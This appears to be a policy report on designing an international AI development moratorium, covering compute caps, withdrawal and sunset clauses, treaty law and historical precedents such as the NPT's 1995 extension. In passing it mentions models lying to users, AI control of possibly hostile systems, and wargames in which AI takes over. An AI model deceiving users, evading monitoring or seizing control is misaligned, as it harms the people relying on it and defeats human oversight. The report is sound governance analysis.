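# Designing an international moratorium on AI development: duration, periodic review, withdrawal and sunset clauses

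## What a moratorium treaty would stop, and the rules for ending any treaty

An international moratorium on AI development would be a treaty in which states agree to halt the training of more capable AI systems and to reconsider the halt later. Unlike the drafters of a permanent ban, its drafters must therefore settle how long the halt should last, who decides when it ends, and on what terms a state may leave early. No such treaty exists, but researchers have published several proposals since 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has written two of them as treaty text, article by article. Both aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

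### What the MIRI agreement would restrict

The later of MIRI's two texts is the MIRI agreement of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its central rule is a compute cap, a limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train one AI system. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. No state legally bound by the treaty (a "party") could carry out or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train only after disclosing the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, and after American and Chinese inspectors at the facility had approved the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The technical body that administers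 the agreement could make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

The cap is low enough to rule out training at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It is also less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Existing models could stay in use, since many have published weights that cannot be recalled. Further training of those models would have its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, which is meant to prevent large-scale changes to them.

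Computation is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap five years after signature would match one that needed 3^5 = 243 times as much computation at signature, or roughly 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The agreement therefore also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, more efficient AI chips, and techniques for spreading training across many sites. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis stay legal. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as unavoidable, because capability would still rise under a treaty that limited only computation.

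Inspectors can't check any of this unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility and file a register of the chips' types, locations and serial numbers, then update it at least every 90 days. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The limit is 16 because a hidden cluster that small would take a long time to reach the banned scale. Running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the approval rule applies, and about two years to reach the banned scale of 10^24 FLOP.

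### Why its authors want a halt, and what it would cost

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, that is, to make its goals reliably match what people want. A modern AI system's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written by engineers, and present methods fail even at easier tasks, such as stopping models from lying to users. They put much weight on an estimate of about 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction, a risk they consider unacceptable by the standards of any other industry. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from surveys and from statements by prominent researchers and executives. A reader who puts the risk at 0.1% will want a much shorter halt, or none.

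How long the halt should last is disputed. Scher and colleagues think it may have to last decades. They grant that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that allows for a long halt, because world leaders could still decide later that a shorter one is enough. One objection is that a short pause would be enough if AI systems could take over alignment research. They reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it would already be dangerous.

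They concede that the world would forgo useful capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would take losses. Governments could also abuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, though the authors think an unrestrained race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They do not promise that the halt would hold. A state outside the treaty, or a secret programme in a member state, might continue development, and leaders could then have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. The treaty's exit clauses have to account for that choice.

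### The other drafts

MIRI's earlier text, the MIRI treaty draft, appeared in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Miotti and Wasil, in *Taking Control* (2023), proposed a global compute cap and a multinational consortium for advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), preferred a conditional treaty, in which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee work above a compute threshold and could order a pause. These proposals mainly covered the restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, addressed how such a treaty should end, and recommended a first term of five years with exit at four months' notice. The MIRI agreement would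 last as long as the danger does, and states would have to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing.

### Four ways for the limits to stop applying

Suppose ten states conclude a treaty in 2028 with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and one of them, Norland, has a strong AI industry.

Termination ends the treaty for every party. If the ten parties terminate it in 2036, all of them, including Norland, may train AI models at any scale from then on.

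Withdrawal is one party's lawful exit. If Norland announces in 2031 that it is leaving, the cap stops binding it after the notice period (the time between the announcement and its taking effect). The cap still binds the other nine parties, which now face a competitor that can train without limit. In a treaty between only two states, withdrawal by either one also terminates the treaty, because the remaining party has no one left to owe obligations to. A treaty built around the United States and China would come close to that even with many members. If both left, the smaller states would legally remain parties, but a cap on countries without frontier AI companies would stop very little AI development.

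Suspension temporarily stops some or all of a treaty's obligations from applying, while every party remains in the treaty. For example, if inspectors discovered an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP in a neighbouring member state in 2032, Norland and the other parties might suspend the cap for six months while they negotiated, after which it would apply again. In practice, suspended obligations may not resume. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and that treaty has since expired.

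Relaxation keeps the treaty running with looser limits. In 2034 the ten states find that safety research has met a condition written into the treaty, and they raise the cap to 10^25 FLOP. Norland may now use ten times as much compute in a training run, but it must still register its chips and admit inspectors. Finke calls the trigger for this change a relaxation condition, and he treats termination as the extreme case of relaxation because a high enough cap restrains nobody. He found no specific criteria for ending the whole treaty in any of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed, so drafters who want them have no model to copy.

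### The default rules of treaty law

Most treaties settle at least some of these matters in their own articles. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* fills the gaps. In LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the International Trade Centre describes the Convention as a codification of binding customary law, rules that states must follow whether or not they have joined a treaty containing them. Customary status matters for an AI treaty because the United States signed the Convention but never ratified it.

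Article 42 allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave, only under the treaty's own provisions or the Convention. Article 54 sets out the two ordinary routes. A treaty can end under its own terms, so if the Norland treaty has a clause ending it in 2038, it ends in 2038. The parties can also end it at any time if they all consent. The ten parties could agree to end the Norland treaty in 2033, but a single refusal would keep it in force.

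Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP in Norland would plainly qualify. The nine other states, if unanimous, could then suspend or end the treaty, either in their relations with Norland or altogether. One state acting alone may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", but may not terminate it for the rest. A covert attempt at superintelligence would fit that description very well. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may terminate outright.

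Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, is deliberately narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of their remaining obligations. Finke suggests that a state outside the treaty might trigger the article by gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. This is the most likely trigger, but it looks weak on two of the three tests. The MIRI agreement has provisions aimed at such states, so its parties could hardly claim that they had not foreseen the change. The obligation not to train above 10^24 FLOP would also be the same as before, even though keeping it would have become more dangerous. It would be similarly hard to call faster algorithms unforeseen, since the drafters have already published an estimate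 of the yearly rate of improvement.

### A treaty with no term and no exit clause

If the ten states could not agree on a duration or a right to withdraw, and left both out of the treaty, Article 56 would apply. Under that article, no state may withdraw by default. To leave, Norland would have to show either that the parties intended to permit withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

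Norland would find it hard to prove that the parties intended to allow withdrawal. Every treaty in Finke's survey, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, has a clause on ending or leaving it. Diplomats know how to write such a clause, so leaving it out looks deliberate. Norland has a better argument based on the nature of the treaty, which is that a moratorium is temporary by definition, so its members cannot have meant to bind themselves forever. But this supports an eventual end for all ten members more than it supports one member leaving in 2031, and a promise that nobody will build superintelligence loses most of its value once one capable state is exempt. Even if Norland established a right to withdraw, it would have to give the others at least twelve months' notice.

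The remaining routes depend on other states or on events. Article 54 requires the consent of all nine other parties, and Article 60 requires another party to have materially breached the treaty first. To use Article 62, Norland would also have to follow a set procedure, at least among states that have joined the Convention. It would have to notify the other parties, give its reasons, and normally wait at least three months. If any state objected, the parties would have to seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, any of them could start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. If Norland began training without completing this process, it would be repudiating the treaty, which is a material breach, and the other nine could respond under Article 60.

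If members cannot shut down one another's AI projects, as Finke assumes, a state that violates the treaty mainly damages its own reputation. He argues that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little room for national decisions. Omitting the exit clause may therefore do less to make the treaty permanent than it seems to. A state that is determined to leave but has no lawful way to do so also has no reason to announce its departure in advance, so the other members lose the months of warning that a notice period would have given them.

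### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about halting it. Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue in May, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). At a September summit, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super Intelligence" is the White House's new name for AI in general. After their November meeting in Shenzhen, President Trump announced that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according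 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some of the pressure for a halt now comes from the industry. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the US government to have the power to stop advanced development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, though this would be a domestic power rather than a treaty. On 3 December, Trager (2026) saw little hope for now of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI development and proposed an international standards body as the realistic short-term option, in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*.

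## How long the treaty should run

Published proposals range from five years to no end date. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about how hard the alignment problem is and how long governments can keep a halt effective.

A duration clause can take three forms. Under a fixed term, the treaty ends on a set date unless the parties extend it. If Norland and nine other states conclude a five-year treaty in 2028, their limits lapse in 2033 unless extended. Under a minimum term, the parties cannot end the treaty (or, in some versions, leave it) before a set date, and it continues after that date until they end it. With an eight-year minimum, Norland would have to wait until 2036, but the treaty would not expire automatically then. A treaty of unlimited duration has no set date and lasts until the parties end it, replace it, or leave in such numbers that it no longer has much effect.

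### What the drafts propose

MIRI wants a treaty with no fixed end date. Article XV, the duration clause of its September 2025 draft in *If Anyone Builds It*, opens with "The Treaty shall be of unlimited duration." Scher and colleagues intend the later MIRI agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Both texts leave room for building superintelligence once people know how to do it safely, so neither is a permanent ban.

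ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its *A Narrow Path* sets out laws and institutions that, if governments carry them out correctly, should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. This is a target for how long the measures should hold rather than a treaty term. A treaty of unlimited duration could meet the target, and so could a five-year treaty that the parties kept renewing. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, has since argued for a treaty to ban superintelligence, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

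Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, would slow AI development under a US-China deal instead of halting it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the plan aims for superintelligence around 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" in Axios' *First look* (2026).

Finke proposes the shortest term, five years with a possible two-year extension. The five years are for setting up an organisation that would work out when development can safely resume, so the length has little to do with how long alignment research might take. He recommends a short term because nobody can yet write a good test for ending the halt, and he expects a period under the restrictions to produce evidence that would help in writing one.

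### The case for a long term

The main argument for a long treaty is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. If the problem takes fifteen years, a five-year halt ends with ten years of work left. Scher and colleagues also expect world leaders to want at least several years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power in a few hands, even if alignment turns out to be easy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Plan A, similarly told Axios that a delay gives society more time to prepare.

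Too long a term is also easier to correct than too short a term, but only if the treaty's voting rules make it easy to end the treaty early. Parties to a long treaty can end it once they no longer need it, whereas parties to a short one must agree on an extension while AI companies are waiting to restart. Under the default rule of treaty law, however, all the parties must consent to ending a treaty early. Suppose that in 2035 nine of the ten parties believe that development is safe, but the tenth has fallen behind and wants to keep its rivals from resuming. The treaty would stay in force. Finke warns that some actors may spend resources on preserving an agreement after it has become unnecessary.

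The evidence consists mostly of disagreement among experts about how hard the problem is, so it supports only the claim that a halt might take decades. That justifies allowing the treaty to last for decades, but not requiring it to.

### What a long halt would cost

A halt costs more each year it lasts, because the lost growth compounds. Finke assumes that unrestricted AI would bring a substantial and sustained rise in economic growth, but gives no figure. If it raised growth from 2% to 3% a year, a five-year halt would leave the economy about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and a twenty-year halt about 18% smaller. A halt would also delay medical and scientific advances.

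Another worry is that a halt without an end date may never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one and would probably do more harm than good. The essay divides earlier moratoria on technology into those that ended soon and those that became lasting bans. The first group includes the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 halt on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous), and a partial American halt on genetic screening in 2013. The second includes the moratoria on human cloning and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

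The moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed almost two years before the test ban replaced it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The cases in the first group are more encouraging, because both halts ended when better rules were ready to replace them. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA work once they had agreed on safety guidelines, and the US government began funding gain-of-function research again in 2017 under a new review process.

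An AI treaty could become permanent simply because nobody acts to end it, but early collapse looks like the greater danger. Few companies stood to lose much from a ban on cloning people, whereas an AI treaty would hold back one of the world's largest industries, which would press for an end to the limits every year they lasted.

### Whether AI could shorten the halt

If AI systems can do alignment research, work that would take people decades might fit into a few years. This is the strongest reason to think a short treaty term could be enough. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, since disbanded, to automate alignment research, and that is also a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

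The time automation would save depends mainly on how much of the work AI cannot speed up. Suppose that alignment would take human researchers twenty years, and that AI systems can do four-fifths of the work ten times as fast. The job then takes 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 years, which nearly fits Finke's five-year term. If AI can speed up only half of the work, the job takes 1 + 10 = 11 years, and even infinitely fast AI would not bring that below ten.

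Some of the work does look hard to speed up. AI systems are most useful for work that a computer can score, such as lowering the rate at which a model deceives its users on a fixed set of tests. It is harder to tell whether a new theory of alignment is right, or whether a method that works on today's models would work on a superintelligent one. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might want the field to have a record of several years of success before they lift the limits, and AI can't produce that record any faster.

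Scher and colleagues grant that automating the research might work if companies had a detailed plan for it and acted far more cautiously than they do now. No company had published such a plan by November 2025, when the paper was written. Scher and colleagues also doubt that early systems would be capable enough to do the research and that stronger ones would be safe enough. People would have to be able to trust the systems, or else get useful work out of systems they don't trust. The second approach, called AI control, uses monitoring and restrictions to keep a possibly hostile system from doing damage. The paper considers both conditions unlikely to hold, and argues that it would be hard to establish with confidence that either one did.

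Supporters of a slower build-up answer that alignment researchers need capable models to study, large amounts of compute for experiments, and capable assistants, as well as time. On this view, a treaty that freezes AI at a low level gives researchers many years but makes each year less productive. A treaty body could respond by granting extra compute to safety researchers who show they need it, and the MIRI agreement lets its technical body make exceptions for activities it considers safe. How much of the lost productivity such exceptions would restore depends on how generous the body is.

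The right length for the treaty depends partly on where the cap is set. A halt that starts with stronger models might need less time, because those models would be better research assistants. But it would also start closer to the danger, and inspectors would have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as what developers are training.

### How better algorithms erode the cap

The limits themselves may also become weaker over time. Take the 16 H100 chips that anyone could keep outside the declared facilities. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, each performs about 990 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Running at half its peak, the cluster manages

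16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second.

Hardware running at about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second would need about four years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP, and few groups would try to run a secret project that slow.

If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, which Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, then after five years training a model to a given level of performance would take 1/243 of the compute. In about six days, the 16 chips could train a model to match one that took 10^24 FLOP when the treaty was signed. The run would also be legal, because it would use only 4 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the 10^22 at which the agreement starts to require approval.

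The group would not have to wait five years either. If it started on the day of signature with the methods available then, it would finish after four years, but if it first waited 16 months for better algorithms, it would finish about 27 months after signature.

The table shows how long the 16 chips would need to match a model that took 10^24 FLOP at signature, for several rates of improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | At signature | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
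|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 years | 6 days | 36 minutes | under a second |
| 2 times | 4 years | 46 days | 34 hours | 2 minutes |
| 1.5 times | 4 years | 192 days | 25 days | 11 hours |
| 1.2 times | 4 years | 1.6 years | 236 days | 38 days |

The smallest figures are not literal predictions, because the calculation counts only arithmetic and ignores the limits that memory and data would impose, and no one knows whether a threefold yearly gain could continue for two decades. Training at 8-bit precision would halve every figure. Matching a model that took 10^24 FLOP at signature would not be a catastrophe in itself, because the agreement allows models of that size with approval. But the same arithmetic applies to larger models. A model that took 10^26 FLOP at signature would occupy the 16 chips for 400 years at first, but for only about 20 months after five years of threefold yearly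 improvement.

One remedy is to tighten the limits as algorithms improve, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, calls for. This works for a while, but to keep the hidden run at four years under threefold improvement, inspectors would have to lower the chip limit from 16 H100s to one after about two and a half years. Soon after that they would be regulating ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and possibly unworkable.

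This is why the MIRI agreement bans research that would make training much more efficient. The ban matters more the longer the treaty runs. Suppose governments want a hidden cluster of 16 chips to need at least a month to train a model that matches the 10^24 FLOP model, throughout the treaty's life. Under a five-year treaty, algorithms could improve by a factor of 2.2 a year, so the treaty would only need to slow the historical trend somewhat. The limit would fall to about 1.5 a year under a ten-year treaty and about 1.2 under a twenty-year treaty. Holding improvement to 1.2 would require shutting down most of the field for the full twenty years.

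Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Even if the ban otherwise worked perfectly, one discovery of that size would shrink the four-year run to about seven months, perhaps with little warning. A different approach to AI that needed far less computation could make the cap irrelevant.

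Scher and colleagues hope that enforcement will be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Their small number is less reassuring now that AI systems do part of the work. Existing models would stay in use under the agreement, so a small group with a few chips might use one to search for better algorithms. Stopping this would mean monitoring how people use models as well as how they train them, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive.

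### Whether long halts break down

Critics of a long halt doubt that states would keep to it for decades. Governments change, wars begin, and a country that once depended on imported chips may learn to make its own. A state that gained from the treaty in 2028 could have good reasons to leave by 2040. More countries may also be able to build advanced AI by then, which would make a replacement deal harder to negotiate.

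People who have run wargames of agreed limits on AI report that the limits often break down. But in one tabletop exercise, an unusually alarmed and competent American government led an international pause, the pause held, and the human side won easily. In another, China wanted to prevent a takeover by AI but had too little leverage to get the United States to agree, and the AI side won. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, so it tested whether states could reach an agreement in time. A few hours of play can reveal pressures that drafters have missed, but it's weak evidence about whether a real treaty would last twenty years.

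A treaty's risk of collapse adds up over the years. If a treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 77% chance of lasting five years, 60% of lasting ten and 36% of lasting twenty. At 2% a year, the chances are 90%, 82% and 67%. These figures assume a constant risk, but the real risk would vary, and nobody has measured it.

These odds favor a short term only if a collapse does more harm than a planned ending. A twenty-year treaty that collapses after eight years still provides eight years of delay, three more than a five-year treaty that expires on schedule.

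Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A would hold back AI software while the world built up massive amounts of compute. The extra compute could help safety research, but if the deal failed, it would also make a runaway burst of AI progress much faster. If the stock of AI chips grew by 50% a year under a treaty, it would be about 8 times larger after five years, 58 times after ten and more than 3,000 times after twenty, so a late collapse would be far more dangerous than an early one. Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, rivals would be able to destroy compute built since it began, in part through kill switches that they control in each other's facilities, but those switches might not work in a crisis.

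The MIRI agreement has a milder version of the same problem. It requires chips to be registered and their use monitored, but it allows them to keep running. Scher and colleagues chose this approach to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they acknowledge that it would let a state break out quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Leaving the chips running is easier to defend for a five-year treaty than for a twenty-year one, because over twenty years more chips can accumulate and the treaty has more time to fail.

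How long a halt can last also depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a US-China halt without global enforcement might delay AI development by a couple of years. A treaty with too few members would delay it by only a few years, even if the treaty were written to run for twenty.

### Why states often choose finite terms

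States often limit a treaty's duration because they don't know what they will gain or lose from it. Finke cites work by Koremenos and Nau (2010) on how withdrawal terms can encourage states to join a treaty. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has similarly explained finite terms as a form of insurance. A state that fears a bad deal can sign for a few years, see how the treaty works out, and then renegotiate, though renegotiation takes effort and may fail.

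Suppose Norland thinks the treaty is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2 to it each year, and that it will learn which after five years. If it has to commit for twenty years, its expected gain is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, but it may lose 40. Signing for five years, with the option to continue for the other fifteen if the treaty suits it, looks much better because the expected gain rises to 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 10 = 25 and the worst possible loss falls to 10.

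But other states can also decline to continue. Suppose that one rival has the same uncertain prospects, independent of Norland's, and that the treaty lasts beyond 2033 only if both want it to. The chance of a full twenty years falls to one in four, and Norland's expected gain falls from 25 to 13.75. Norland still does better than it would under a twenty-year commitment, so it would ask for the shorter term. Everyone else would get a treaty that would probably end after five years. If early termination raises the risk of human extinction, most of the harm would fall on people whose governments had no part in the decision, and Norland's calculation doesn't include them.

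Finke expects governments to change their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other policy areas, and so to want a plausible way out. He rates a fixed time limit high on precedent and on verifiability, since anyone can tell when it has expired, but low on accuracy, because the date has no connection to whether AI has become safe. Companies that expect the limits to lapse could also spend the final year preparing to scale up, and interested parties would know when to lobby.

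Finke's survey includes treaties with fixed terms and treaties of unlimited duration. START, which cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, had a term of 15 years, and its successor New START had ten. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons had an initial term of 25 years. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty all have, or had, unlimited duration. States have been more willing to accept a treaty with no end date when giving up a weapon than when limiting one they meant to keep, though the ABM Treaty is an exception. An AI moratorium falls between these cases, because its members would give up superintelligence for now while many of them still hoped to build it.

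Treaties of unlimited duration have still ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, thirty years after its conclusion. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade ended more happily, when the 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization absorbed its rules. Both arms control treaties lasted about three decades, which is in the range that MIRI thinks an AI halt might need. Two cases can't establish a typical lifespan, but they show that rival powers can keep an open-ended limit in place for that long.

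### Minimum terms and the Washington Naval Treaty

A minimum term protects a treaty through its early years without committing anyone to an end date. Under the Paris Agreement's modest minimum term, no party could give notice of withdrawal during its first three years. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but the three-year bar and a one-year notice period delayed the exit until November 2020. The United States still left, but so late that a new administration took office and rejoined within months.

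The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest historical model for an AI moratorium with a long minimum term. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size of their warships and the calibre of their guns. Finke finds the treaty relevant because it set numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed, much as a compute cap would.

Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936. Any of the five parties could end it for all of them on that date by giving at least two years' notice, without stating a reason. If nobody gave notice in time, the treaty would continue until two years after someone did.

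Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest possible date. The treaty ended on 31 December 1936, almost fifteen years after its signature and as soon as its minimum term allowed. Finke regards it as a relative success, though he notes that several parties had broken it in spirit or outright before the end. The minimum term may have kept Japan in a treaty that it would otherwise have left sooner, or the treaty may have lasted only because Japan was not ready to leave until the 1930s.

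An AI treaty could not safely copy the naval treaty's fifteen-year term. Naval designers learned to get more fighting power out of each ton, but a limit on tonnage still restrained a navy in 1936. With algorithms improving threefold a year, fifteen years would multiply what a developer could get from each unit of computation by about 14 million. States that had promised not to end the treaty would then be bound by a cap that no longer stopped determined evaders. With a minimum term of five years and no fixed end date after it, the research ban would not need to be nearly as effective. To set a minimum of ten years or more, the parties would need good evidence that the ban is holding yearly algorithmic gains to about 1.5 times or less, which they can't have when they sign.

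## What happens when the term ends: expiry, renewal or continuation

Suppose Norland and its nine partners sign a five-year treaty in 2028 and have not agreed on what to do next when the term ends in 2033. The treaty's default outcome is what then happens to the compute cap, and the drafters have to choose it years in advance. The limits can lapse unless the parties renew them, or continue unless the parties end them. A treaty can also require a conference to decide, but the drafters still need a rule in case the conference fails to decide.

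### Who gains from each default

Suppose that another five years of the treaty would leave each of the other nine states better off by 2 and Norland worse off by 3, and that any decision needs all ten votes.

If the treaty lapses by default, Norland can end the limits by doing nothing. The other nine governments would lose 18 between them, so Norland can demand concessions worth up to 18 for its vote, perhaps as exemptions for its companies. If the treaty continues by default, Norland needs all nine to agree to end it. It would have to offer them at least 18 for something worth only 3 to itself, so the limits stay and Norland gets no concessions. The governments' preferences and the voting rule are the same in both cases.

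Even if Norland liked the treaty, it could use this power by threatening to let the limits lapse, and the others couldn't be sure it was bluffing. Letting the limits lapse by default also helps AI companies that want them gone, because they need only one government to block renewal.

When a conference has to decide how long a treaty will last, the states whose votes would complete a majority gain bargaining power. They can ask for concessions that have little to do with the treaty's duration, as many states did in 1995.

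### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five states kept their nuclear weapons for the time being and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while all other members promised not to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Germany and Italy objected because they relied on an alliance with the United States instead of their own nuclear weapons, and that alliance was not guaranteed to last forever.

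Italy proposed that the NPT run for fixed terms that would renew automatically, with each government free to leave at the end of a term. Bunn (1994), who had worked on the treaty as an American official, traced in *The NPT and Options for Its Extension in 1995* how the drafters kept the idea of successive terms but rejected the right to leave at the end of each one. Under the compromise in Article X, a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force, and a majority of all the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

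The article did not let the parties end the treaty at once, and it had no rule for a deadlock. As 1995 approached, some developing countries said that the treaty would expire automatically. Graham, who led the American campaign for extension, replied that only a conference of the parties could settle its future. In a working paper attached to Wisnumurti's *Letter Dated 27 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* (1995), the non-aligned states agreed that the parties were deciding only how long to extend the treaty. But if no option had won a majority, nobody could have been certain that the treaty was still in force. Bunn thought the conference might have to recess until talks on a nuclear test ban made progress.

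The vote gave the states without nuclear weapons leverage over the five that had them, for the first time since joining. Some non-aligned states wanted to use it by extending the treaty for only about two years unless the nuclear powers concluded a test ban. Bunn warned that the treaty could then end in 1997, because it provided for only one extension conference and a second might be illegal. He added that states fearing its collapse might start planning weapons programmes before then. He proposed a series of 25-year terms, each following the last automatically unless the parties voted to stop.

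According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, the most likely outcomes before the conference seemed to be indefinite extension by a divided vote or rolling 25-year terms by consensus. South Africa had sought support for rolling terms but failed to unite the non-aligned states behind them. Under pressure from the United States and its allies, it backed indefinite extension with stronger reviews.

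The NPT Review and Extension Conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995 with 175 states taking part. The president's account in the conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three rival proposals. Canada's, for indefinite extension, eventually had 111 sponsors. Indonesia's, for rolling terms, had 14, and Mexico submitted the third alone. Canada's side had enough votes to win, but many governments feared that the treaty would lose authority if it was extended over the objections of a large minority. Bunn had also warned that the losing states might leave the treaty.

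The winning side therefore bought wider support. The conference's *Final Document* (1995) contains what the states got in return:

- Reviews would continue every five years, with preparatory meetings in the years between.
- Negotiators would complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996 and start early talks on banning the production of fissile material for weapons, and the nuclear powers would pursue reductions in their arsenals.
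- A separate resolution, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The Arab states, led by Egypt, had made their agreement to an extension depend on progress there.

On 11 May the conference adopted the extension without a vote, on the ground that a majority supported it. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes this as a consensus that there was a majority. Even this description overstates the agreement. Malaysia's delegate told the meeting that there was no consensus, that a secret ballot would have produced a different result, and that indefinite extension gave the nuclear powers a "carte blanche". Syria refused to agree to any extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty.

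The nuclear powers got a permanent treaty that day, mostly in exchange for promises. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. There is still no ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and no nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. States that had agreed to the extension in return for these promises could not reverse it. They could complain at review conferences, but these cannot end the treaty. Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. Malaysia had argued that rolling 25-year terms would in effect be indefinite but would preserve a regular chance to hold the nuclear powers to account.

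A vote on making an AI moratorium permanent would give states without frontier AI companies the same kind of leverage, but only once. They would do better to ask for things that others can deliver before the vote, such as access to computing power for medical research, than for promises to negotiate.

### New START's expiry in 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Under Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, it would expire ten years after it entered into force in February 2011 unless the two governments agreed to extend it, which they could do by no more than five years.

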